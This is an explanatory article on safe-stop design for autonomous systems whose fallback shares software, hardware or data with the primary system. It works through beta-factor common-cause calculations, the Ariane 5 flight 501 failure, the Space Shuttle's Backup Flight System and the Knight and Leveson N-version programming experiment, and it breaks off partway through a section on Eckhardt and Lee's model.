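# Safe stops for autonomous systems when the fallback shares software with the primary system

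## What a safe stop requires and how a shared fault can defeat it

A safe stop is an end to operation that leaves people and surroundings at acceptable risk. Driverless cars, drones, rockets, factory robots and AI agents need a way to reach one when their control fails, and rules and technical standards often require it. The primary system controls normal operation, and engineers usually provide a fallback, which is hardware or software that takes over when the primary system fails or reaches its limits. A fallback helps only if the failure leaves it working. If it runs the primary system's software, reads the same sensors or draws on the same battery, one fault can disable both.

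If a driverless car's main computer fails at 100 km/h, cutting the computer's power leaves the car moving at about 28 metres per second with nothing steering or braking. Even steady braking at 4 metres per second squared takes about seven seconds and nearly 100 metres. Throughout that time, something has to keep the car in its lane, work the brakes and preferably track the traffic behind. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, in *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), therefore prefers a controlled stop in the lane to letting a disabled vehicle coast to a stop and perhaps hit something.

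### The stop path

To stop this car safely, some part of the system has to detect the fault, decide to stop, choose how to stop, carry out the stop, and keep the car safe once it has stopped. These five steps make up the stop path, and a failure at any of them can defeat the stop.

A dead computer is easy to detect, because a timer can raise an alarm when its regular signal stops, but one that keeps sending plausible but wrong commands is much harder to catch. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys how automated vehicles prepare for such events and finds that designers mostly handle internal faults reactively, with the fallback acting once the system has observed or reliably inferred the fault. If a fault misleads the monitor as well as the driving software, a working fallback therefore goes unused.

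To decide whether and how to stop, a vehicle needs information about its surroundings, such as whether the shoulder is free and whether a lorry is following closely. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation by several of the same researchers, in which a remotely driven car loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking rate and the following vehicle's reaction time, and concluded that straight-line braking can be unsafe in that situation. The result rests on assumed values and a conceptual risk assessment, not on crash records, but it is enough to show that hard braking in lane should not be treated as safe by default.

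The last two steps need energy and working actuators. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium says that a car capable of about 120 km/h should reserve enough power to brake to a controlled stop, and that whatever keeps it stationary afterwards should not depend on power. The consortium also describes a car that loses its main power supply in stop-and-go traffic and drains its reserve before it can reach the side of the road. The car stops in a live lane even though detection and planning both worked.

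Engineers call a system fail-safe if it can safely switch off when it fails. An electric heater with a thermal cut-out is fail-safe because it is safe when off. A fail-operational system must keep working after a fault, at least long enough to stop safely, as a car travelling at 100 km/h must. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann et al., 2021) found that some authors call a system fail-operational if it keeps a core function going until it reaches a defined state, while others expect it to continue at full performance. The paper itself reserves the term for full performance and calls reduced operation "fail-degraded". The looser sense is the useful one for a driverless car, which may need only slow, limited steering and braking to stop safely.

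An example from Stolte and colleagues shows how the two properties fit together. Two electric motors turn a car's steering rack. When one develops a fault, a protective mechanism forces its torque to zero, so that motor is fail-safe. Switching it off is safe only because the other motor, if strong enough, keeps the steering working. Both motors also take their commands from one electronic control unit. Stolte and colleagues assume for the example that this unit is fail-operational, but in a real car that would have to be demonstrated.

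They also insist that these labels apply to particular combinations of faults, not to a system as a whole. The car industry regularly assumes that only one fault occurs at a time. A design can pass every test under that assumption and still be unable to handle a single cause that disables two components together.

### Minimal risk conditions and failure mitigation

Much of the vocabulary for road vehicles comes from *J3016* (2021), in which SAE International, a vehicle engineering standards body, defines levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. *J3016* uses "automated driving system" (ADS) for the hardware and software that can perform the whole driving task without a human driver, so the term covers only Levels 3 to 5. An ADS may work only within an operational design domain, which is the roads, weather, times of day and other conditions its makers designed it for. A person must be ready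 to take over when a Level 3 ADS issues a request, while an ADS at Level 4 or 5 must operate without relying on a person to do so.

SAE defines a minimal risk condition as "a stable, stopped condition" to which a user or an automated driving system (ADS) may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Other documents call the driving that leads to this condition a minimal risk manoeuvre. SAE does not define that phrase and refers instead to the "fallback" of the driving task. Depending on the failure and the location, reaching a minimal risk condition may mean stopping in the current path, leaving the active lanes, or returning to a depot.

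At Levels 4 and 5, the ADS can reach a minimal risk condition only if it still functions after the failure. In one of SAE International's examples, a computing module fails and the ADS uses a redundant module to complete the stop. In another, the main electrical supply fails and the ADS switches to a backup source. *J3016* defines terms rather than setting design rules, so it doesn't specify whether the spare computing module runs the same software as the failed one. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) says that an ADS needs redundancy across most of its elements so that no single fault prevents it from reaching a minimal risk condition. A bug present in both computing modules is also a single fault, and adding modules does not fix it.

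SAE uses the term "failure mitigation strategy" for a function of the vehicle, rather than the ADS, that brings the car to a controlled stop in its path. It may apply when a Level 3 user ignores repeated requests to take over, or when a rare catastrophic event leaves the ADS unable to perform the fallback, such as the loss of backup power after the main supply has failed, or the loss of its computing capability. SAE distinguishes this from reaching a minimal risk condition and places it outside the scope of its taxonomy. It says Level 4 and 5 vehicles "may" have such a strategy.

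If one software fault stops both the main and the redundant computing module, the car is no longer covered by the part of the standard that requires the ADS to reach a minimal risk condition. It is covered instead by a part that only describes what some vehicles do. The last layer, the failure mitigation strategy, may not be separate from the ADS either. SAE International acknowledges that an ADS may in practice share processing modules or operating code with other vehicle systems. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium wants vehicles to keep enough ADS sensing and control for a controlled stop even while a failure mitigation strategy is running, which is possible only if part of the "incapacitated" ADS still works.

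The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, criticises the definition of the minimal risk condition. *J3016* lets the condition vary with the type and extent of the failure, including failures of the ADS. Smith argues that the condition is then whatever stop the damaged ADS can still make, so an ADS that makes that stop always meets the standard and Level 4 becomes a tautology. A system designed so that it can stop only in its own lane would qualify as Level 4, although such a feature has long been the standard example of Level 3.

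Smith's remedy is to split the term. The *attainable* minimal risk condition is the state the car can reach given the limits of the ADS, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The *expected* one is the state it should reach given only the limits of the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no ADS could get the car to the shoulder, so a stop in the lane is both attainable and expected. If the car instead hits a deer and loses critical sensors, the ADS can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, and a stop in the lane may be the best it can do. But the wheels and brakes still work and the shoulder is still there, so the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder, which the ADS has failed to reach. Smith treats inadequate backup power the same way, because it limits what the ADS can do without changing the expected condition.

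*J3016* can be partly defended, because it treats its example of a Level 3 car that stops in lane after the user fails to respond as failure mitigation, and so does not count every stop as a minimal risk condition. But it also allows a stop in the current travel path to count as one, and the same stop in the same lane can be classified either way depending on how much of the ADS still works. Smith concedes that his version requires somebody to draw a line between the ADS and the rest of the car, and it is not obvious which side a brake actuator falls on. His distinction still matters a good deal for a fallback that shares parts with the primary system. Under the attainable reading, the more the two share, the less the car can do after a shared failure, and the less the definition requires of it. Vehicle rules that make the minimal risk condition a legal duty have the same problem if they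 keep the loose definition.

Stolte and colleagues define a safe state as one in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". A minimal risk condition is only the condition that the car's safety mechanisms bring about, and its risk may still exceed what society accepts. A draft of ISO 21448, a standard on hazards from inadequate performance, equates the two terms, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 distinguishes them. The distinction seems right. A car that has lost power and stopped without lights in the fast lane of a motorway at night may well be in the best condition it could reach, but it is not safe.

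### Random faults, systematic faults and common causes

Whether a second copy helps depends on the kind of fault. Random hardware faults, such as a capacitor drying out or a connector working loose, come from wear, heat, vibration, radiation and small manufacturing flaws. They occur at unpredictable times, so two physically separate computers are unlikely to fail in the same minute. Engineers can count these faults, estimate their rate, and reduce the risk by adding a second unit.

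Systematic faults lie in the design, specification, software or training data. Every copy of the system contains them, and the same conditions trigger them in every copy. If a routine divides by zero when two timestamps coincide, it does so on the primary computer and, given the same timestamps, on the backup. Adding more identical computers does not remove this weakness. The computers may run for years without trouble, but that is little evidence of how they will behave when two timestamps first coincide.

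Nuclear engineers have long studied shared faults because a reactor's shutdown system usually has several parallel divisions. *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis* (2020) examines a reactor trip system with four divisions. If the processors in all four come from one manufacturer and run identical software, they could fail together, so the analysis adds that joint failure as a separate event.

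This is called a common-cause failure, in which two or more supposedly separate parts fail from one cause. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) divides it into a failure cause and a coupling factor, the similarity or connection that lets the cause reach several components. When both computers run the same program, a bug is the cause and the shared program is the coupling factor. Designers rarely know the bugs in advance, but they can list the coupling factors, which are fairly numerous in an autonomous system.

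| What primary and fallback share | How one fault can reach both |
|---|---|
| Source code | The same input triggers the same bug in both. |
| Libraries | Two separately written programs call one mathematics or messaging package and inherit its errors. |
| Trained model | Both misread the same object in the same way. |
| Training data | Two different models have never met an overturned lorry, and both miss it. |
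| Specification | Two teams correctly build what the document asks for, and the document omits the case. |
| Sensor data | A misaligned camera or a wrong position estimate misleads both. |
| Operating system | A crash or a scheduling error halts every program that runs on it. |
| Computer | A failed processor or an overheated board stops both. |
| Power | One blown fuse or one empty battery shuts both down. |
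| Network | The command to stop has to travel over the link that has failed. |
| Update channel | One faulty release reaches both on the same night. |

With a second computer, battery or radio link, the primary and fallback systems no longer share that piece of equipment. They can still share code, models, data or specifications, which a manufacturer reproduces exactly in every new unit.

Sharing can also be deliberate and partial. In the German research project UNICAR*agil*, as Stolte and colleagues describe it, the normal driving function continuously produces an emergency path and a maximum speed profile alongside its ordinary plan. A separate emergency function, Safe Halt, takes the path and profile as inputs. This gives good protection if the driving function crashes, because Safe Halt still has a recent plan for stopping. Protection is much weaker if the driving function's model of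 the road is wrong, because the emergency path may contain the same mistake and Safe Halt then needs its own way to detect it.

### How much sharing costs

A short calculation shows how quickly common causes become the main reason both systems fail. Suppose the primary system fails at a rate of λ per hour, a fraction β of those failures (the beta factor) also disable the fallback, and the fallback has a probability q of failing independently when called upon.

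Failures with a shared cause occur at the rate βλ, and every one of them is unprotected, because the fallback has gone too. The remaining failures occur at the rate (1 − β)λ. The fallback handles most of these and fails in a fraction q of them, which contributes (1 − β)λq. Adding the two gives

rate of unprotected failures = λ[β + (1 − β)q].

This example uses λ = 10⁻⁴ per hour, or one failure in 10,000 hours of driving, and q = 10⁻³. These values are illustrative and don't describe a real vehicle. The right-hand column repeats the calculation for a fallback that is a thousand times more reliable.

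| β | Unprotected failures per hour, q = 10⁻³ | Unprotected failures per hour, q = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.05 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.20 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

When nothing is shared (β = 0), the fallback cuts the rate of dangerous failures by a factor of 1,000. At β = 0.05 it cuts the rate by a factor of about 20, and at β = 1 it provides no reduction. Making the fallback a thousand times more reliable lowers the rate by a further factor of 1,000 when β is zero, but by less than 2 per cent when β is 0.05. The two terms in the bracket are equal when β is roughly as large as q, here about 0.1 per cent. Above that point, improving the fallback's own reliability lowers the rate less than separating it from the primary system does.

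For a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, λ = 10⁻⁴ means one primary failure a day. With fully independent fallbacks, a car's primary and fallback would both fail about once every 1,000 days. At β = 0.05, this would happen about once every 20 days.

*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) traces the beta factor to the engineer Fleming and describes it as still the default model of common-cause failure in standards such as IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. The paper gives generic values of about 1 to 10 per cent for well-designed redundant equipment, and larger ones where the components share their environment, design or maintenance. In its experiments it labels 5 per cent realistic, 20 per cent poorly separated and 50 per cent stressed. A β of 0.05 is thus ordinary for careful hardware design, but even that value removes most of the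 benefit in the table.

β depends on how much of the primary system's failure rate comes from causes that the fallback shares, so it can be below 1 even when both run identical software. It equals each cause's share of the primary's failures times the chance that the cause also disables the fallback, summed over all causes. Suppose that half the failures come from hardware and half from software, and that a hardware fault also disables the fallback 2 per cent of the time. If the fallback runs the same program and every software fault stops both, β is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.51. If it runs a different program that shares only one library, and that library accounts for a tenth of the software failures, β drops to 0.06. The second figure assumes that the two programs otherwise fail independently, which is doubtful, since separately written programs can fail on the same inputs.

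The formula's inputs are hard to estimate. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) points out that even for hardware, engineers generally have a lot of information about a component's total failure rate but very little about failures that affect several components together. Estimation is harder for software, which fails whenever the triggering conditions occur rather than by wearing out. Its failure rate therefore depends on how often those conditions arise, and a new city, season or release can change it suddenly. Engineers also normally repair a fault once they find it, so the record of past failures describes versions of the program that are no longer in use.

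According to Interoperable Europe's summary of *IEC 61508-6:2010*, the IEC 61508 method for quantifying common-cause failures covers hardware-related ones. The standard deals with software through separate tables tied to the required level of safety integrity. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) tried to extend the beta factor to software in digital control systems, using software-specific attributes. Their method is disciplined, but its estimates still depend heavily on judgement. In *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Liu and Ma (2026) still list common-cause failures and robust reliability estimates among the challenges of digital control in nuclear plants. Makers of driverless cars change their software far more often than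 nuclear operators do, so there is good reason to doubt a precise beta factor for a car's driving software.

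## Ariane 5 and the Space Shuttle: an identical backup and a separately written one

A software fault destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996. It stopped a navigation unit and its identical backup within a tenth of a second of each other, so the beta factor for this fault was 1. The European Space Agency and the French space agency, CNES, set up an inquiry board under Jacques-Louis Lions. Its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), explains in detail how one error reached both units. NASA had worried about the same kind of failure in the 1970s and gave the Space Shuttle a backup with separately written software.

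### The loss of flight 501

Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference units. Each contained laser gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer that calculated the rocket's motion and orientation. The active unit sent these figures to the main computer, which steered by swivelling the nozzles of the boosters and the main engine. The second unit had the same hardware and software and ran in parallel. If the main computer detected a failure in the active unit, it switched immediately to the second, provided the second was working.

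The units' software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Part of it aligned each unit before launch by finding the vertical and true north while the rocket stood still. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode. If the countdown stopped in its last seconds, the launch team could restart the countdown without a fresh alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They did this once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the function to keep running, but the engineers kept this behavior so that the two rockets would have common software.

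The alignment function calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer. A 16-bit signed integer cannot hold a value larger than 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value stayed below that limit for as long as the function ran, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

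| Seconds after the main engine ignition command | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 | Both units enter flight mode, and the alignment function keeps running. |
| about 7 | The rocket lifts off. |
| 36.7 | The conversion fails in the backup unit, and its processor shuts down. |
| about 36.75 | The same conversion fails in the active unit, which shuts down and leaves diagnostic data on the data bus. |
| moments later | The main computer reads the diagnostic data as flight data and swings the nozzles to their extreme positions. |
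| about 39 | The rocket is flying at more than 20 degrees to the airflow. The boosters tear away, and the self-destruct system fires. |

The backup failed first, so the main computer had nothing to switch to when the primary unit failed. It kept steering and corrected for a deviation that had not occurred. The two units had separate gyroscopes and processors, but they were on the same rocket and measured the same velocity, so the same value caused both to fail.

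The self-destruct system, the rocket's last protective layer, did work. It activated when the links between the boosters and the main stage broke, so it did not rely on the navigation data. The debris fell on swamp and savanna near the launch pad.

The programmers knew that such conversions could fail. Their analysis found seven variables at risk, and they protected four. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected because the computer had a maximum workload target of 80 per cent and because they believed the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Lions found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

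Investigators had unusually good evidence for a software failure. They recovered both units from the debris, read their memories, inspected the code and reproduced the failure in a simulation using the actual trajectory.

### Why the units switched themselves off

The rocket could have survived the failed conversion. The conversion raised an exception, a signal that a program has met a condition it cannot handle normally. As the specification required, the supplier had built the unit to respond to any exception by reporting a failure, storing the details in memory and shutting down its processor.

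Switching off a faulty unit is a sensible response to a random hardware fault. A unit with a damaged memory chip may send bad data, and the other unit can take over. Lions traces the rule to a culture in the Ariane programme of "only addressing random hardware failures". When the cause was a design error, the rule switched off two units with no physical fault. Restarting them in flight was not feasible, because a unit cannot easily recalculate its attitude after losing it. Switching off one unit was safe only while the other kept working, as with the two steering motors that Stolte and colleagues describe.

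The board wanted the opposite presumption, that software is faulty until the best available methods show it to be correct. It recommended confining an exception to the task that raised it, and never letting a sensor stop sending its best estimate. This would probably have saved flight 501, because the failed calculation served no purpose after lift-off. As a general rule, however, it would also keep a unit with a real hardware fault transmitting, and the main computer would need some way to tell good estimates from bad ones.

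A realistic test would also have exposed the error, without a second version of the software. The supplier could have put the unit on a turntable and fed it simulated accelerometer signals for the Ariane 5 trajectory. Engineers at the integration site ran many complete simulated flights, but they used software models instead of the real units. In 1992 they had dropped a plan to include the real ones. They considered the units already qualified, partly by their service on Ariane 4.

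### The Shuttle's fifth computer

The Shuttle orbiter was aerodynamically unstable, and its crew could not control it without computers. It carried five identical computers, and during ascent and re-entry four ran identical copies of the Primary Avionics Software System (PASS), written by IBM. According to the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996), these four compared their inputs and outputs every 3 to 4 milliseconds, and the system could drop a computer that did not match the others.

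John Garman, a NASA software manager, explains why the Shuttle used four computers in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (1981). NASA wanted full operation after one failure and a safe return after a second. A majority vote needs three computers, so the Shuttle had to start with four to still have three after losing one. This protected it well against broken hardware, but a serious bug in PASS could stop all four computers together and leave the crew in what Garman calls "an inert mass of tiles, wires, and airframe".

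In *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes*, Chevers recalls that a review panel raised two objections before the first atmospheric test flights: keeping the computers synchronised was too complex, and the crew had no direct manual control. Apollo crews could bypass the electronics and fire the thrusters directly, but Shuttle crews could not. In a companion paper, Humphrey and Price list three remedies NASA considered: more redundancy inside the primary flight software (PASS), a complete second version written by an isolated team, or a smaller backup written by a partly isolated team. NASA chose the smaller backup because it judged that the PASS designers were already doing everything practical and that a complete second version would cost too much.

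This became the Backup Flight System (BFS), which ran on the fifth computer. Rockwell, the orbiter's manufacturer, was responsible for it and shared the programming with two other organisations. Engineers call such a program dissimilar software. A NASA training presentation (2022) quotes the definition in the aviation software standard DO-178C, which says only that the technique "may avoid some sources of common errors". The next section covers how much it helps in controlled experiments.

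The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) describes how the BFS could complete an ascent or a re-entry and keep the orbiter under control in orbit. It fitted into the memory of one computer because it had no software for the rest of the mission. The first version, for the atmospheric tests, had about 12,000 words of code, and its early aim was only to hold the vehicle steady while the crew bailed out. The version for orbital flight was no longer simple, with almost 100,000 words, though PASS had more than 400,000.

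### Taking over from the primary software

The crew had to engage the BFS by hand. Until they did, a hardware circuit kept it from sending commands on the flight-critical data buses, according to the *DPS Familiarization 2102 Workbook*, a crew training manual. NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System* explains that a redundant manual switch then transferred all the necessary buses, sensors, controls and displays to the fifth computer. The crew could not switch back to PASS afterwards.

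Before engagement, the BFS followed the flight by reading the sensor data that PASS requested. It also took a little more data directly from the PASS computers, compared the four copies and checked that the values were plausible. If data arrived on a bus at unexpected times, the BFS stopped reading that bus. The BFS sent none of its results back to PASS, so its errors could not spread to the primary software that way.

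Once PASS failed, the BFS received no fresh data and could stay ready only briefly, so astronauts trained to decide quickly whether to switch to it.

The two systems had different code, different operating systems and different main developers. They also had a good deal in common:

- **Requirements.** Garman writes that both teams worked from the same requirements specifications. Jenkins, in *Advanced Vehicle Automation and Computers Aboard the Shuttle*, a later NASA history, says that the BFS had its own set. Humphrey and Price say that the BFS team reviewed all existing PASS requirements to see which applied, which suggests a separate document with largely inherited contents.
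- **Computer, language and compiler.** All five computers were the same model. Both teams programmed in HAL/S and used the same compiler, from a company called Intermetrics. Intermetrics also wrote part of the BFS, and by 1993 it was the contractor for independent checks of both systems.
- **Sensor data.** Before engagement, the BFS depended on PASS to request readings from the sensors. After engagement it read them itself, but they were the same sensors.
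- **Test data.** To save money, the BFS team reused material from PASS testing. Chevers reports one test case in which the two systems agreed closely and both were wrong. The error would not have had a major effect on a flight, but afterwards the team did more analysis of its own.

### What the backup could have rescued

No crew had engaged the BFS in flight by the time of the National Research Council's 1996 study, and NASA dropped a planned trial in orbit. A version of the software flew on eight practice landing approaches in a modified F-8 fighter in 1977. Most of the evidence about the BFS's value therefore comes from simulators and later analysis of faults in PASS.

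James Orr, who had tested the primary software, collected the faults that could have killed a crew in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (2015). Some of these faults had flown on missions before engineers found them on the ground. For each of those, Orr considers whether engaging the BFS would have helped.

The BFS's clearest success came in a simulator on 30 September 1981. The crew of the second Shuttle mission was practising an emergency landing in Spain after the loss of all three main engines when all four PASS computers froze. Two engine failures in quick succession had restarted a routine before it finished its first pass. The routine then used an invalid value to choose its next instruction and jumped into unrelated code. After that, the computers did nothing but log the same error every 345 microseconds. The crew engaged the BFS after ten seconds, and it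 worked. The same fault had been in the software on the first Shuttle flight.

This was very similar to the Ariane 5 failure. In both cases, a program received a value it was not written to handle, and every copy stopped, but the Shuttle could switch to a separately written program.

Another fault was in the software that controlled the fuel supply to the orbiter's small steering jets. If an engine failed at the wrong moment, the fault could cut the jets off from all fuel, and engaging the BFS would not have restored the supply. The sequence of events needed to trigger the fault was unlikely, but software with this fault flew on 24 missions before engineers found it in March 1986.

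A third fault, which engineers found in 1984, could make PASS mistime the commands to fire the solid boosters' separation devices. Orr puts the probability at 1 in 6 for the mission then on the pad. The crew would have had four seconds to engage the BFS, because PASS also cut the electrical power to the boosters. NASA corrected the software before the flight. Independent code is of little use if the primary system has already removed something the backup needs, or if the crew has no time to engage it.

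### The timing fault of April 1981

About 20 minutes before the Shuttle's first scheduled launch, on 10 April 1981, technicians and astronauts tried to start the BFS, but it would not synchronise with PASS. NASA postponed the launch by two days.

Garman traces the problem to a difference between the two designs. PASS ran its tasks by priority, so an urgent task could interrupt a less urgent one. The BFS gave each task a fixed slot of time, and it could follow the sensor readings only if PASS requested them at predictable times. Late in development, the PASS developers therefore changed their software so that all but a few of its repeating tasks started in step with a common counter. The exceptions included the task that checked for commands from Mission Control. PASS would not have needed this change without the BFS.

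The error was in PASS's calculation of the counter's start time. The four computers had to agree exactly, and they would have got slightly different times if each had read a clock, so they took the time from the first entry in a queue of scheduled tasks. The queue was supposed to be empty when the first computer started up, and if it was, that computer could use its own clock.

About two years before the launch, a programmer added a routine that put an entry in the queue before the calculation. The entry was so close to the current time that it did no harm. A year later, somebody lengthened a delay in that routine to solve an unrelated problem. From then on, each first start-up had a 1 in 67 chance that the computer would calculate a start time that seemed to have passed already. The operating system would then postpone the start by one cycle.

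This happened when the first computer came on, 30 hours before the planned launch. Nearly every task ran one cycle late. The check for commands ran on time, so the BFS registered it as one cycle early. Jenkins gives the offset as 40 milliseconds. The BFS stopped reading the two groups of buses that carried the mistimed requests, as it was designed to do with data it could not rely on.

Restarting the computers cleared the fault, but engineers could not restart them while they were managing a fuelled vehicle on the pad. The engineers did so that night, and the Shuttle launched on 12 April. They worked out the full cause about eight hours after lift-off. Garman adds that the same thing had apparently happened in a laboratory four months earlier without anyone recognising it.

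The error in PASS stopped the launch because the backup depended on the primary software's timing. Chevers rightly credits the BFS with detecting the error, and notes that later analysis showed the mission could have flown safely with it. Garman agrees that the error was not critical to the flight, and PASS had been running for almost 30 hours without trouble.

### When a fallback adds faults

Garman describes another drawback of connecting the two systems. When a PASS computer was overloaded, it delayed its less important tasks and usually recovered, but the delays could cause the BFS to lose track of PASS. The crew would then have had to decide whether PASS was failing or only overloaded, and they would normally have stayed with it. Garman also reports that people on the project still argued over whether the Shuttle was any more reliable than it would have been if PASS had matured without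 a backup.

The formula in the previous section can express the argument. Let μ be the rate of dangerous failures that the fallback itself introduces. The total rate is then

λ[β + (1 − β)q] + μ,

compared with λ for a system with no fallback. The fallback reduces the danger only if

μ < λ(1 − β)(1 − q).

With the earlier illustrative values of λ = 10⁻⁴ per hour, β = 0.05 and q = 10⁻³, the limit on μ is about 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The fallback would do more harm than good only if it were almost as dangerous as the primary system. If better testing cut λ to 10⁻⁶ per hour, the limit would fall to 9.5 × 10⁻⁷. A backup that clearly improves safety when the primary software is new may therefore do more harm than good once that software matures, unless the backup matures too. The 1981 fault does not count towards μ, because it delayed a launch but endangered nobody.

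NASA originally intended to remove the BFS after the test flights. Humphrey and Price explain that NASA kept it because reports of PASS errors were declining only gradually and planned changes to the software would keep introducing new errors. That was a sound reason, and it applies even more strongly to any system whose maker updates the software every few weeks.

### Which faults each backup could survive

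| Fault | Ariane 5's second unit | The Shuttle's BFS |
|---|---|---|
| A component breaks in one computer | Takes over, as its designers intended | Seldom needed, because three PASS computers remain |
| A coding error stops every copy of the primary program | Stops as well | Can take over if the crew acts in time |
| The requirements omit a case | Has the same omission | May have the same omission |
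| The computer model has a design flaw | Has the same flaw | Has the same flaw |
| The primary system disables something essential before the switch | Cannot undo it | Cannot always undo it |

Separately written software might have saved flight 501. The 16-bit format was a coding choice, and a second team could have chosen a larger one. But that team would still have worked from a specification that left out the rocket's trajectory and ordered a shutdown after any exception.

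Any replacement would also have had to take over automatically, because Ariane 5 broke up a little over two seconds after its units failed, and the Shuttle crew in the simulator needed ten seconds to engage the BFS. An automatic switch needs a reliable way to detect the failure, but Ariane's main computer interpreted diagnostic data as flight data. Later designs for driverless cars use a separate checker to detect failures.

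Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* suggests that detection is usually the harder problem. The NASA study covers 55 incidents, most of them in aerospace. In 85 per cent of them, the software produced wrong output rather than stopping. In 40 per cent, the cause was missing code for a situation nobody had foreseen. The incidents are not a random sample and some of the classifications are subjective, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Prokop concludes that a dissimilar backup should start from different requirements and have its own tests. The BFS team wrote its own code but took most of its requirements and many of its test cases from PASS.

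## The Knight and Leveson experiment: does separately written software fail separately?

NASA gave the Space Shuttle a separately written backup because it expected the backup's faults to differ from those of the primary software. N-version programming extends this idea to several versions of the same program, written from one specification by teams that don't talk to each other. A computer runs every version on each input, and a voter takes the majority answer. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and his colleague Chen developed the technique in the 1970s as a software counterpart to redundant hardware.

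The technique's promised reliability depends on the versions failing independently. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. By then, the Airbus A310 already used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used two for signalling around Gothenburg. Some advocates argued that each version would need less testing than a program used alone, and one suggestion was to buy programs by mail order from hobbyists.

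### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

John Knight at the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson at the University of California, Irvine, asked their students to write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program takes up to 100 radar echoes, checks them against 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Students at Virginia wrote nine versions, and students at Irvine wrote 18.

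All the students wrote their programs in Pascal from one specification, which Knight and Leveson had rewritten after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other and gave them 15 worked examples for debugging. A program entered the experiment once it had passed 200 random tests. Each program was given a different set of tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

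Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Each run produced 241 yes-or-no results. A program failed a run if it crashed or if any of its results differed from the 28th program's.

Six of the programs never failed on any of the million inputs, the average program failed on 0.07 per cent of them, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 127. Three or more failed on 704 of those inputs, where independence predicts fewer than one such input in the million. Eight programs failed together on each of two inputs.

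Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption by calculating how many standard deviations separated the observed number of joint failures from the predicted one. The result was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

Individual pairs of versions differed widely from the averages. Version 7, from Virginia, failed on 71 inputs, and version 12, from Irvine, failed on all of them too. If version 7 had been a primary system and version 12 its fallback, the beta factor would have been 1, as it was for Ariane 5's identical navigation units. Version 18 failed on 115 inputs, but on none of those where version 7 failed, so with version 18 as the fallback the beta factor would have been 0. Nobody could have predicted this difference from how the students had produced the versions.

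### The mistakes the programmers shared

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. The uncorrelated faults they describe are ordinary slips. For example, one programmer typed the wrong array index, so a calculation used one point's coordinate in place of another's, and that program failed 1,297 times.

The shared faults were subtler. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. With exact arithmetic the two comparisons always agree, but the programs used limited precision and got borderline cases wrong. Another part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. More than one programmer checked whether the angle at one of the points was zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This omission made one version fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among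 the 231.

Knight and Leveson blame these mistakes on a weak grasp of numerical analysis and geometry, not on the specification. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in other people's programs.

The experiment covered only one task, and the longest program had 1,004 lines. Most of the programmers had worked for less than a year outside their degree courses. Knight and Leveson therefore claimed only that the programs did not fail independently on this problem, and that N-version systems may be less reliable than people calculate by assuming independent failures.

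### Why separate authors fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee had already offered an explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). Their model treats writing a program as drawing one at random from all the programs that people might write to a given specification. The proportion of those programs that fail on input x, written θ(x), measures how hard the input is.

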